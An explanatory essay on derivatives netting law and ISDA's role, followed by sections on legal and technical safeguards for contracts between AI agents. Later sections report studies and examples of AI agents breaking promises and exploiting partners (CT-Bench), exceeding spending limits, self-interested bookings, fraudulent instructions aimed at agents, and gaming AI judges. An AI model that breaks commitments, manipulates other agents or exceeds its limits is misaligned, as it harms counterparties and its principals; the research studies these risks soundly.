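ISDA has written a model law for governments to copy, the Model Netting Act. An early version makes a netting agreement enforceable on its own terms against an insolvent party, whatever the liquidator does. It also protects the contracts from gambling laws, because a swap can look like a bet on interest rates. The central bank can extend the act to new kinds of contract by issuing a notice. ISDA (2018) issued an updated version with a guide for legislators.

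ISDA's list of jurisdictions with netting legislation grew from 43 entries in March 2015 (Paech, 2016, *The Value of Financial Market Insolvency Safe Harbours*) to 76 by 18 May 2026, when another 13 jurisdictions were considering legislation. ISDA updates the list from its members' reports (ISDA, 2018). The list is only a rough guide to where netting works. It omits the Netherlands and Hong Kong because they have no specific statute, although ISDA has netting opinions for both. It includes Qatar only because of the separate legal regime in its financial centre.

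A bank therefore relies on a legal opinion from a law firm in the counterparty's country, which analyses whether ISDA's termination and netting terms would survive the counterparty's insolvency there. The bank needs this opinion whichever law governs the contract, so a swap under English law with a Brazilian bank still requires an opinion on Brazilian insolvency law. ISDA's *Netting and Collateral Opinions* explains that ISDA generally updates the opinions every year and that each has its own assumptions and qualifications, so a bank has to read the whole opinion before relying on it. ISDA also commissions separate opinions for international financial institutions, which may be immune from ordinary court proceedings.

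ISDA had opinions for 90 jurisdictions in 2025, when Saudi Arabia became the last G20 member to recognise close-out netting. The Saudi Central Bank published its rules in February. They closely follow ISDA's model act and apply if the central bank supervises at least one party. ISDA then commissioned a Riyadh law firm, STAT, to write two opinions, one on the Master Agreement and one on a version for Islamic finance (ISDA, 2025). In July, the country's Capital Market Authority issued similar rules for the dealers and investment managers it supervises, and ISDA extended the opinions to cover them in November (ISDA, 2025). The rules do not protect two Saudi companies dealing with each other if neither authority supervises them.

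Yazeed Alnafjan, the central bank's deputy governor for financial innovation, told ISDA that the bank wanted to make the financial system more resilient and develop the domestic derivatives market. He said the bank had worked with ISDA and learned from other G20 countries. He also said that the world's derivatives had a gross market value of $17.6 trillion at the end of 2024, but that legally enforceable netting reduced the credit exposure by 83 per cent, to $3.0 trillion.

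Those figures help explain why governments adopt ISDA's text, but they don't include the losses netting causes for other creditors, among them suppliers and employees whom ISDA doesn't represent. A legislature or regulator has to weigh those creditors' interests, because ISDA, which drafted the text, represents the parties that gain from netting.

### Do the exemptions make crises worse?

The United States enforces netting through the safe harbours in its Bankruptcy Code, the exemptions at issue in Metavante's case. In *The Derivatives Market's Payment Priorities as Financial Crisis Accelerator* (2011), the Harvard law professor Mark Roe identifies six ordinary bankruptcy rules that bind derivatives counterparties much less or not at all.

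| Ordinary creditor of a bankrupt company | Derivatives counterparty |
|---|---|
| Must stop collecting debts and cannot seize collateral | Can collect and sell collateral at once |
| Must often return payments it received on old debts in the last 90 days | Can keep them, including late deliveries of collateral |
| Has limited rights to set off what it owes against what it is owed | Has broad rights to do so |
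| May have to return assets that the company sold too cheaply | Is exempt in most cases |
| Has limited rights to end its contracts | Can choose whether to end them |
| Must wait while the company decides which contracts to keep | Does not have to wait |

Congress extended the exemptions in stages up to 2006, mainly to stop one firm's failure from bringing down others. Roe argues that the exemptions also gave firms less reason to worry about the strength of their counterparties. In the earlier example of three trades worth a net $8 million, B's failure would have cost A $10.5 million without netting or collateral, but only $2.1 million with both. If the chance of B failing in a given year rises from 1 to 5 per cent, A's expected loss rises by $420,000 without these protections and by $84,000 with them. The protections therefore leave A with one-fifth as much reason to charge B more or trade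 with somebody else. Repealing the exemptions would still leave A some protection, because a secured creditor keeps its claim on collateral even when it has to wait for it.

Roe's main example is the insurer AIG, which had about $100 billion of equity when it failed in 2008 and had sold credit default swaps on $400 billion of debt. Because AIG had the highest credit rating, its counterparties at first accepted a promise of collateral if its rating fell or the debt lost value, rather than asking for collateral immediately. Ordinary creditors would have found this promise unreliable, since a bankrupt company can often recover collateral that it handed over in the 90 days before bankruptcy, but the exemptions meant that AIG's counterparties could expect to keep theirs. Goldman Sachs bought protection from AIG on about $14 billion of mortgage securities, and Roe thinks the exemptions made Goldman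 more willing to do so.

He acknowledges other explanations, such as Goldman failing to understand the risk in time. He also cites a report that Goldman's collateral would not have covered all its losses, which suggests the exemptions cannot fully explain its confidence. The government rescued AIG, so no bankruptcy court tested how much the exemptions were worth.

The investment bank Bear Stearns relied on repos, in which a firm sells securities and promises to buy them back, often the next day. Repos work like short-term loans and have bankruptcy exemptions similar to those for derivatives. Between 1990 and its collapse in 2008, Bear's net repo borrowing rose from two to six times its equity. Roe argues that lenders would have lent less or charged more if a bankruptcy could have tied up their collateral. But he concedes that the growth of the market may also have led Congress to extend the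 exemptions.

One objection to Roe's argument is that if derivatives counterparties bear less risk, other creditors bear more and should watch the firm more closely. Roe replies that those creditors often know little about derivatives, and that one of them is the US government, which ends up supporting large firms but has no contract in which to demand a higher price.

Edwards and Morrison reach a different conclusion in *Derivatives and the Bankruptcy Code*, where they discuss Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. The Federal Reserve arranged a rescue because it feared that the fund's counterparties would all terminate their trades and sell the collateral at once, driving down prices for everyone. The exemptions gave the counterparties the right to do this, although Congress had intended the exemptions to keep a failure from spreading.

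Edwards and Morrison nevertheless think the exemptions may be justified on other grounds. Bankruptcy law stops creditors from seizing assets so that a viable business can keep operating. A factory may be worth far more with its specialised machinery, but a company can usually replace a swap in the market. Letting a creditor terminate the swap therefore does little damage to the business. Creditors might, however, disguise ordinary loans as derivatives to get the same treatment.

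Defenders of the exemptions stress how quickly derivatives change in value. American Banker's *Congress Should Keep "Safe Harbors" for Derivatives* contrasts derivatives with most other unfinished contracts in this respect. If B becomes insolvent owing A $8 million on a swap and A cannot terminate it for six months, the debt could grow to $15 million, or the swap could move in B's favour. A cannot safely replace the swap either, because B's liquidator might later decide to keep the original, leaving A with two swaps.

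Paech puts more weight on liquidity, the ease with which firms can trade and raise cash. He accepts that the exemptions can speed up contagion but would address this through financial regulation rather than repeal, which would shrink markets that depend on quick access to collateral. He also notes that American bankruptcy law is unusually protective of debtors. In countries such as England and Germany, ordinary creditors have stronger rights, so the gap between them and derivatives counterparties is smaller and Roe's criticism is weaker there.

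Nobody can know how 2008 would have gone without the exemptions, so the evidence for Roe's theory consists of a few failures, each with several causes. His point about incentives still seems sound. Paech's answer depends on regulators doing some of the monitoring that the exemptions discourage private firms from doing, and regulators did not do enough of it before 2008.

### Lower capital for netted trades

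Bank capital is money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. Under the international rules from the Basel Committee, the capital a bank needs for its derivatives depends on what a counterparty's failure could cost. This exposure has two parts, the current cost of replacing the trades and an add-on for how much that cost might rise. The Committee first allowed netting of the current cost. In 1995 it extended the relief to the add-on, using the formula

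net add-on = 0.4 × gross add-on + 0.6 × NGR × gross add-on

The net-to-gross ratio (NGR) is the cost of replacing the trades if netting applies, divided by the cost if it doesn't. In the three-trade example, A would be owed $15 million on two trades and owe $7 million on the third, for a net $8 million, so the NGR is 8/15. The net add-on is then 0.4 + (0.6 × 8/15) = 0.72 of the gross add-on.

If the gross add-on was $10 million, netting reduced it to $7.2 million and cut the total exposure from $25 million to $15.2 million. For a counterparty that was a bank in a developed country, the rules of the time required capital of 1.6 per cent of the exposure, so A needed $243,200 instead of $400,000. Repeated across thousands of counterparties, this saving was a strong reason to sign an ISDA agreement, which fits Habib Motani's recollection that the 1995 change won over many firms.

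Even if the trades offset one another exactly, so that NGR was zero, 40 per cent of the add-on remained, because trades that cancel out today may not after prices move.

The capital relief came with conditions that influenced the contract. A bank needed written legal opinions that its netting would hold up in court, which created much of the demand for ISDA's opinions. Contracts with a "walkaway" clause, which lets the solvent party keep money it owes to a defaulter, did not qualify. Regulators did not have to ban the clause, because banks that used it had to hold more capital.

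In 2014, the Basel Committee published a new formula, the standardised approach to counterparty credit risk, to replace the old one. It sets the exposure at 1.4 times the sum of the replacement cost and a more detailed estimate of how much that cost could rise. The old formula inferred future offsetting from the trades' current values. The new one uses the trades' characteristics, so it offsets two opposite swaps on the same interest rate over similar periods, but not a swap against an oil contract. It also takes better account of collateral.

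The current argument is about netting across different products. In December 2025, ISDA urged American regulators to recognise that a client's repos and futures can offset each other. The regulators' proposal of 19 March 2026 included changes to cross-product netting, and ISDA reported that the banking industry widely saw the proposal as a big improvement.

### From late paperwork to clearing houses

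Two decades after a backlog of unsigned contracts brought the dealers together in 1984, a similar backlog built up in credit default swaps. Hedge funds often left a trade by transferring it to another dealer without asking the original one. Dealer A might then still believe its contract was with the fund after dealer B had taken the fund's place, and nobody could confirm the trade until the three firms resolved the confusion.

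In September 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in 14 large dealers and, with other regulators, pressed them to clear the backlog of unconfirmed trades. ISDA wrote an amendment protocol that required a fund to get the original dealer's consent to a transfer. Within a year the dealers had cut the number of confirmations more than 30 days late by about 85 per cent. They had solved the first backlog without this kind of pressure, but in 2005, if only one dealer insisted on consent, it risked losing hedge fund business to less careful rivals. The regulators removed that risk by asking all 14 to change together.

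After the 2008 crisis, governments asked for much more. In September 2009 the G20 leaders agreed that firms should send standardised derivatives through clearing houses and report their trades to central databases. In 2011 they added a plan to require margin on uncleared trades.

A clearing house can cancel debts that firms could not cancel in pairs. Suppose A owes B $10 million, B owes C $10 million and C owes A $10 million. No two firms owe each other money, so bilateral netting leaves all $30 million outstanding. If a clearing house becomes the counterparty to both sides of each trade, each firm owes it $10 million and is owed $10 million by it, so the debts cancel.

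Clearing reduces the risk from any one dealer but concentrates risk in a few clearing houses that governments may have to rescue. Roe (2013) criticises the American reforms on this ground, arguing that a clearing house's members have weaker incentives than the public to contain its risks.

For trades that stay outside clearing houses, margin rules now require large financial firms to exchange collateral as prices move, which makes it harder to repeat AIG's build-up. Regulators left many of the details to the industry. They require initial margin to cover nearly all likely price changes over ten days, but if A and B each used their own model, they would argue every day about the amount. ISDA therefore launched the Standard Initial Margin Model in 2016 so that both sides could start from the same method.

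#### Giving up immediate termination

Netting lets counterparties leave a failing bank quickly, but when a large bank fails, the resolution authority may need time to save the parts that still work. It can transfer the bank's contracts to a healthy bank or a temporary one, but if all the counterparties terminate on the first morning, there may be little left to transfer. US law therefore bars counterparties from using the authority's takeover as grounds to terminate until 5 p.m. on the next business day. If the authority moves a contract to a sound firm by then, the counterparty loses the right to terminate it on that ground.

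An American statute that temporarily stops counterparties from terminating their contracts with a failing bank may not bind a London court deciding a dispute over an English-law contract. In 2014, 18 large banks signed an ISDA protocol agreeing to respect such stays under one another's national laws. Governments thus relied on private contracts to extend the reach of their laws.

Fund managers had less reason to join, because they would be giving up a valuable right on behalf of their clients. American regulators then required the largest banks to include the restrictions in their contracts with clients too. ISDA wrote another protocol to make these changes (ISDA, 2018). The protocol also limits a client's right to terminate contracts with one part of a banking group because a related company has gone bankrupt. A client that refused to sign had to agree equivalent terms separately or stop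 trading with those banks.

These stays answer part of Edwards and Morrison's criticism because they slow a run on a large bank. But they last only a day or two and do not generally help a hedge fund such as Long-Term Capital Management, whose failure would be handled under ordinary bankruptcy law.

#### The EU competition case

Private rules can also restrict competition. In 2013 the European Commission accused ISDA, the data company Markit and 13 banks of keeping exchanges out of the credit default swap market between 2006 and 2009. An exchange needed licences for Markit's indices and for the final price from ISDA's auctions, and the Commission took the preliminary view that the banks had used their influence over both organisations to limit those licences. It closed the case against the banks in 2015. In 2016 ISDA and Markit promised to license the material for exchange trading on fair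 terms, and the Commission ended the case without finding that anyone had broken the law. ISDA's ownership of common material had helped rival dealers agree on a contract, but it also gave the association control over material that outsiders needed.

### Turning reporting rules into code

Reporting creates a coordination problem that resembles the battle of the forms. Suppose the notional amount of a swap shrinks each year, and the rules require both parties to report "the notional amount". If one reports the original figure and the other the current one, their reports will not match, though both readings are plausible. ISDA's chief executive, Scott O'Malia, complained in December 2025 that reporting rules were still often inconsistent and duplicative, more than 15 years after the G20 decision.

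In ISDA's Digital Regulatory Reporting project, members agree on what a reporting rule means, and ISDA turns that interpretation into code that firms can run on their trade data. The code uses the Common Domain Model, a machine-readable format that can also represent clauses in an ISDA contract. By March 2026, the code covered eight sets of reporting rules around the world, and the London Stock Exchange Group had built it into a new service for processing derivatives trades.

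ISDA is developing two AI agents for the project, neither of which will trade or sign contracts. A translator agent will read new or revised rules and help convert them into code. The company Gentek AI is building the other, a traceability agent that will let users see when and why ISDA made a coding decision and which part of the regulation it came from.

Shared code makes firms' reports consistent, but if the members misread a rule, hundreds of firms could file the same incorrect report. A translator agent could introduce such errors faster, so a clear link from each line of code to the rule behind it matters more when a model helps write the code. The regulator can still reject the industry's interpretation of a rule, whereas the parties to a contract can define most of its terms as they like.

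### Conduct codes

Some rules for dealers are voluntary. The FX Global Code, for example, sets out principles for behaviour in the currency market. Central banks and trading firms published it in 2017 after scandals over the manipulation of currency benchmarks. Firms can sign a public statement of commitment to the Code, but it creates no legal obligations of its own.

A practice called last look shows what such a code can add. A dealer that quotes a currency price electronically may keep a brief right to refuse a client's request to trade. The request reveals what the client wants to do, which a dishonest dealer could use to trade for itself first. A contract could define when the two parties have a deal, and FIX messages could report the acceptance or refusal. Under the Code, dealers should not use the client's request for their own trading before they accept or refuse it.

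The Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body that grew out of a British review of market misconduct, writes standards for a wider range of markets, and its members confirm each year that they follow them. Neither body can order a firm to pay damages, so the pressure to comply comes mainly from clients, reputation and regulators. The FCA, for example, has formally recognised the FX Global Code, so following it tends to show that a person has met proper standards of market conduct.

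A similar code for AI agents could cover conduct that is hard to describe in every contract, such as hiding instructions in a message to manipulate another company's agent. It would have the most effect if large customers refused to deal with companies that had not signed it.

### The UN model law on automated contracting

AI agents need a more basic kind of legal support than a netting statute. Before two companies can rely on a deal between their agents, they need to know that a court will treat it as a contract and be able to tell whom it binds. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on these questions, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), in July 2024. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on it without a vote on 4 December.

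The law applies to computer systems that can act without a person reviewing each step, whether or not their behaviour is predictable. The UN Information Service (2024) confirms that this includes AI and deals between machines. Its main provisions are short:

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 5 | A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did |
| 6 | A contract may consist of computer code and may use information that keeps changing |
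| 7 | The parties can agree how to attribute a system's actions; otherwise, they belong to the person who uses the system for that purpose |
| 8 (optional) | A party sometimes cannot rely on an action that the other side did not expect |
| 10 | Using an automated system does not by itself excuse a breach of the law |

Under Article 7, the deal that the purchasing agent closed above its reduced spending limit would count as its employer's action, and the employer could not deny this merely because the result was unexpected. Other national laws, such as those on mistake, would still determine the consequences.

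Article 8 would help the employer only if the employer could not reasonably have expected the purchase and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the employer did not expect it. The supplier could not see the new limit, so it would probably keep its sale. The result could be different if a hotel's agent offered $400 rooms for $4, because the buyer should recognise the mistake.

That test is harder to apply when both sides use agents, because somebody has to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore appeal, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had caused trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the trader who had gained from them sued. The Court of Appeal considered what the trader's programmer knew when he wrote the software. It found that he had not known of any mistake, so the exchange was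 liable. Article 8 also covers what a party should have known, which might give the losing side a better chance. But a programmer's knowledge is an awkward substitute for an AI agent's if the agent chose its own strategy months after the programmer wrote the software.

Like ISDA's netting act, UNCITRAL's text has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's earlier laws on electronic commerce have reached more than 100 jurisdictions, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer ones. ISDA already commissions legal opinions on electronic contracts in countries whose laws follow UNCITRAL's texts, so similar opinions could eventually cover contracts between AI agents.

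The model law does not deal with insolvency. Netting statutes would not help most agents, because they generally protect financial contracts and not purchases of translations or hotel rooms. Two companies whose agents buy such services from each other would have to rely on ordinary rules for setting off debts.

### Singapore's safeguards for agents in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, has focused on how a firm controls its own agents. On 3 July 2026, it published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with a group of financial and technology companies. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework covers agents that might make payments, submit trading orders, approve credit or file regulatory reports.

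Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes how SAFR places checks between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent first declares what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system compares the agent's identity with a register and checks the proposed action against a rulebook, which can include company policy, regulations and the customer's own instructions. It then denies the action, escalates it, executes it automatically or marks it for observation. The system records each decision in a log that the firm can add to but cannot alter without detection.

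A check just before the deal closed would have helped the purchasing agent's employer, because the system would have compared the purchase with the limit then in force. This works only if someone has entered the new limit in the rulebook. The check would not directly help the supplier, which cannot see the employer's rulebook or log and would still need a signed mandate or a promise in a framework contract.

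Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that companies have already applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and work with clients. These examples show that firms can use the framework, but not how often it stops a harmful action or blocks a legitimate one. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. For now, it is closer in status to a conduct code than to the margin rules.

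### FIX's advice to the regulator

The FIX Trading Community had already advised MAS on a separate proposal for guidelines on AI risk. Its *FIX recommends regulatory approaches to AI in trading* (2026) sets out ten recommendations, mainly for clearer definitions and for controls that build on existing rules.

FIX wants an internationally agreed definition of AI in trading, because firms could otherwise define it in a way that exempts their own systems. It also wants detailed inventories of the AI that firms use, and disclosures, modelled on food labels, that list a system's training data, test results, limitations and intended use. Boards would be accountable for whether their controls work, not only for having them. Committees drawn from different parts of a firm would oversee the risks, including those from outside suppliers.

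Several recommendations concern risks that an ordinary test of one system could miss. MAS had proposed to judge AI by its impact, its complexity and how much a firm relies on it. FIX would add how easily a failure could spread to other firms and how sharply a system's behaviour might change after a small adjustment. It also asks for particular attention to language models inside trading algorithms, where an error could affect later steps.

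For testing, FIX would build on EU rules that already require trading firms to assess their algorithms every year, and would strengthen controls throughout a system's life. It suggests its own work on testing and certification as a reference. This is useful advice from people who know trading systems, but following it would also give FIX's voluntary standards more authority than the organisation can give them itself.

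The last recommendation would give firms a clearer test for when a change is large enough to require new approval. FIX lists retraining, new data, fine-tuning, changes to prompts and changes in the speed of the surrounding technology, and proposes that firms judge each by its risk. A bank that rewrote its trading agent's instructions might therefore have to test the agent again, even if the model hadn't changed.

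## Tests of contracts between AI agents

The UN model law and Singapore's safeguards both assume that companies will let their agents make deals. Researchers have begun to use experiments and mathematics to study whether a contract changes how two agents treat each other.

### A board game with promises

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built CT-Bench, a game in which two AI agents, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. The start and finish are green, and the other 14 squares are half red and half blue. To enter a square, an agent must hand in one chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. An agent that reaches the finish scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that gets stuck scores nothing.

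In the main version, the players cannot swap chips. They can only promise to spend chips on some of each other's moves, and nothing forces them to keep the promise. Suppose each needs the other's chips for two moves on a six-move route. If both keep their promises, each spends six of its 16 chips and scores 70. But if Blue goes first and Red then refuses, Red keeps two extra chips and scores 80, while Blue cannot finish its route and scores nothing. The instructions described each agent as selfish and concerned only with its own score.

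The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them either player could finish alone, and on another 20 each needed exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red could finish alone but Blue needed Red's help.

Before the first move, the agents had up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract. An AI model acted as judge, and its job differed for each kind of contract.

| Contract | What the players agree | How the game enforces it |
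|---|---|---|
| Coded trading contract | Which squares each will pay for | The judge turns the deal into a structured list, both players accept it, and software transfers the chip when a player enters a listed square |
| Natural-language trading contract | Which squares each will pay for | The conversation itself is the contract, and the judge rereads it to decide whether it covers each move |
| Points contract | How many points, up to 20, each gives the other for finishing | The judge writes down the deal, both accept it, and software transfers the points at the end |

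The six models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama Maverick and Llama Scout, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B. In the main tests, each model played against a copy of itself.

### Which contracts helped

The normalised joint reward is the two players' combined score divided by 140, the most they could earn together.

| Average over six models | No contract | Coded trading | Natural language | Points |
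|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised joint reward | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Games in which both finished | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Promises outside the contract that players broke | 32% | 29% | 33% | 30% |

Only the coded trading contract made much difference, raising the average combined score from about 108 points to 125. It seems to have helped by reducing the agents' need to trust each other, because software now carried out part of the deal. The agents made 38 per cent fewer informal promises (last row), but broke them about as often as before.

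A second version of the game supports this explanation. In that version, the players could swap chips on the spot, so neither had to go first. The coded contract raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84.

The effect also varied widely between models. Qwen-3-30B, which broke 94 per cent of its promises without a contract, went from 0.52 to 0.82. Qwen-3-235B and GPT-4.1 also improved a lot. Haiku 4.5, which broke only 1 per cent, barely changed, and the two Llama models did very slightly worse.

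On boards where only Blue needed help, the coded contract raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change Red's. Red had the stronger position but often agreed to an equal number of squares each, though it bargained much harder over points. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red first demanded all 20 of Blue's finishing points in return for its help, then settled for 18 while promising nothing itself. GPT-4.1 playing Red gained an average of 12.9 points net when it could see Blue's position and 5.1 when it could not. A dealer that knows its client has no alternative has a similar advantage, and a contract that enforces whatever the parties agree does not reduce it.

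#### The trouble with plain language

On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61 per cent of games with no contract, 79 per cent with the coded contract and 46 per cent with the natural-language contract.

The terms were not the cause, because both kinds of trading contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each player. Each player needed two, so the agents still had to arrange some help informally. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4 under the coded contract, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under the natural-language contract.

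Wyse and colleagues think the agents relied too heavily on the conversation they had just had. When agents declined a further deal under the natural-language contract, their written reasoning cited the existing contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under the coded one. This is some evidence for that view, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The format may also matter because a player can see that a square is missing from a list, whereas a long negotiation can leave the impression that everything is settled.

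The 46 per cent figure is also less certain than the others. The researchers ran most models only once on each board. When they ran GPT-4.1 five times, its rate of joint finishes shifted by 10 percentage points under natural-language contracts, compared with about 3 points or less under coded contracts. The ranking of the contracts stayed the same.

#### Agents built on different models

A smaller test is closer to dealings between two companies, whose agents will often run on different models. In it, GPT-4.1 played 320 games against Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-3-30B on boards where each side needed the other.

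Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B took advantage of its partner, GPT-4.1. When Qwen moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43, and Qwen averaged 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2. With the coded contract, Qwen scored 65.2 and GPT-4.1 scored 48.5. Qwen also benefited from the contract because GPT-4.1 could help it with less risk of being exploited.

When GPT-4.1 was paired with Haiku, the contract slightly lowered their combined score, from at least 130 points to about 120. Haiku kept all its promises and GPT-4.1 kept about three-quarters of its own. A binding contract therefore works somewhat like insurance, in that it leaves a party slightly worse off when the other side turns out to be reliable.

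CT-Bench tests contracts under easier conditions than a real market would offer. The researchers enforced the contracts, so nobody had to sue or establish what had happened. Only two agents played, they met once, and the instructions gave each agent the best route for both sides. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones might plan better contracts or exploit a weak partner more skilfully. The results are good evidence that a contract can help when enforcement is free and certain, but they don't show what happens when enforcement is costly and uncertain.

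### Checking every action before it runs

A much stricter form of enforcement would stop an agent from breaking its contract in the first place. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system in which an agent has to prove that each action complies with the contract before the action can run. They illustrate it with a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights away and obtain a visa. The contract has three constraints:

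- Spending must not exceed €2,000, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a €300 fee in escrow. The agent can reach the outside world only through the Airlock's tools, such as one that books a hotel. For each action, the process is:

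1. The agent chooses a tool and says what it wants to do.
2. The Airlock works out what the agent must prove, using the contract and a description of everything the tool might do.
3. The Airlock checks the agent's proof, which the agent can write itself or get from another program.
4. If the proof is correct, the action runs. If not, nothing happens and the agent receives an error message.

Let C(s) mean that situation s complies with the contract, and D(s, s′) that the action might lead from s to s′. The agent must show that the action is one the tool's description covers, and that

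C(s) and D(s, s′) together imply C(s′)

for every s that fits what the agent can see and every possible s′. Suppose the agent has committed €1,550 and wants a €430 room from a website that may add a fee of up to €50. The total would be between €1,980 and €2,030. The Airlock refuses, because one possible outcome breaks the budget.

In the illustration, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the Airlock rejects the booking. When the agent asks for a rating it gets a 5, and asking again returns the same 5. Later a fraudster emails the agent, telling it to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Neither action has a valid proof, so the Airlock does not have to detect the agent's greed or the fraud. Once the agent has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, it can prove that the job is complete and collect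 the €300 without the family's approval. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

#### What the proof covers

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that once such a contract starts, its constraints hold at every moment until it closes, whatever the agent tries. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed, and that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do. It also assumes that the Airlock's own routine, which runs between the agent's actions and closes the contract before the deadline, respects the constraints. None of these assumptions concerns the agent, so the parties can examine them once and use the system with an agent neither of them trusts.

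Any proof about the Airlock also relies on assumptions about how its records correspond to the world. The Airlock may record that a hotel has confirmed a booking, but the hotel can still give the room to somebody else. A proof cannot remove this risk, but the parties can accept it or assign responsibility for such a failure.

The researchers wrote the mathematics in the proof language Lean, and a computer has checked it. They report no trial with live agents, and the travel session is only an illustration. A trial would have to measure how often agents find proofs in time, what this costs and how much useful work they complete. Measuring useful work matters because an Airlock could have a perfect safety record simply by rejecting everything.

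Simpler limits on an agent's resources have some experimental support. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contracts cap an agent's spending, time and use of computing, and an agent that delegates work cannot hand out more than its own budget. In one test, on a repetitive task, the caps cut the amount of text the models processed by 90 per cent. Such a contract mainly protects a company from its own agents. It can also be less exact than a proof. If an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget and its next call costs 40 cents, a system that counts the cost afterwards will stop it at $5.30.

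#### Enforcing the wrong contract

The Airlock enforces what the parties wrote, even if they meant something else. In one example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could book a flight to Rome in May and a hotel in Oslo in June, prove that it had met every term and collect its fee. The client could not withhold the payment, because the design deliberately removes that power. Sharma's PACT format has a similar weakness, because its acceptance test overrides the written description of the job.

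The researchers suggest using AI models to draft the formal terms, explain them in ordinary language and search for results that comply with the terms but that nobody would want. A model might show the family the Rome and Oslo trip before they sign. This should catch many errors, but it depends on someone recognising the problem. The party that supplies the draft could also propose terms that are consistent but unexpectedly favourable to itself. Reviewed templates would help with both problems, much as ISDA's standard clauses save firms from writing their own.

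### AI models as judges

Some terms are hard to define formally. Whether a hotel suits a family, for example, is a matter of judgement, so the travel contract appoints an AI model to decide. Before signing, the parties agree on the model, its instructions and the evidence it will receive. They also agree to treat its answer as correct.

CT-Bench offers some evidence of how accurate such a judge can be. Its judge, Qwen-3-235B, approved 1,155 moves under natural-language contracts, and Wyse and colleagues found three mistakes among them, an error rate of 0.26 per cent. Each time, the judge had confused a square with a nearby one in the contract. The error rate is low, but the judge only had to decide whether two players had agreed to cover a particular square. Deciding whether a bank valued its terminated swaps in a commercially reasonable way is much harder. The error rate also covers only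 approved moves, so it does not show how often the judge refused a move that the contract allowed.

A fixed judge has no swaps to protect, unlike the banks on a Determinations Committee, and both sides can test it on difficult cases in advance. But a party that can test the judge can also learn how to get favorable verdicts from it. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to win a high rating without being a good hotel. They suggest testing the judge on deliberately misleading examples and limiting how often a party can ask for a new verdict. In CT-Bench the agents argued with each other, but the experiment was not designed to measure whether they could manipulate the judge.

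### Programs that read each other

In theory, some commitments need neither a judge nor an Airlock. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players that delegate their decisions to computer programs, each of which can read the other's code before acting.

The $8 computing job described earlier costs the seller $6 and is worth $10 to the buyer. The table shows their gains, with the buyer's first, if both must act at the same time.

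| | Seller does the work | Seller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | −8, 8 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 10, −6 | 0, 0 |

The buyer and seller are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, the buyer is better off not paying and the seller is better off doing nothing, so they both end up with zero when they could have had $2 each.

Now suppose each side submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep the bargain; otherwise, cheat." The same text can cover both roles, with the buyer's part being to pay and the seller's to work. If both sides submit it, the texts match and each gains $2. If the buyer submits anything else, the seller's program does nothing and the buyer can get no more than zero. Neither side gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz showed that, in any game, programs of this sort can sustain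 any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

#### Two honest programs that fail to cooperate

The weakness is that the programs' texts must match exactly. Suppose two companies each write such a program, intending to cooperate with anyone who does the same, but one programmer names a variable "other" and the second names it "opponent". Because the texts differ, both programs cheat. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an added comment, which has no effect on what a program does, would prevent cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) expects cooperation to fail this way when somebody from a different community writes a slightly different version. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers the identical-text solution unlikely to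 work in practice for this reason.

Users of ISDA contracts have a similar interest in identical text, so they make their changes in the Schedule and leave the printed form untouched. If an industry body published one official program for agents, companies could likewise copy it exactly instead of writing their own.

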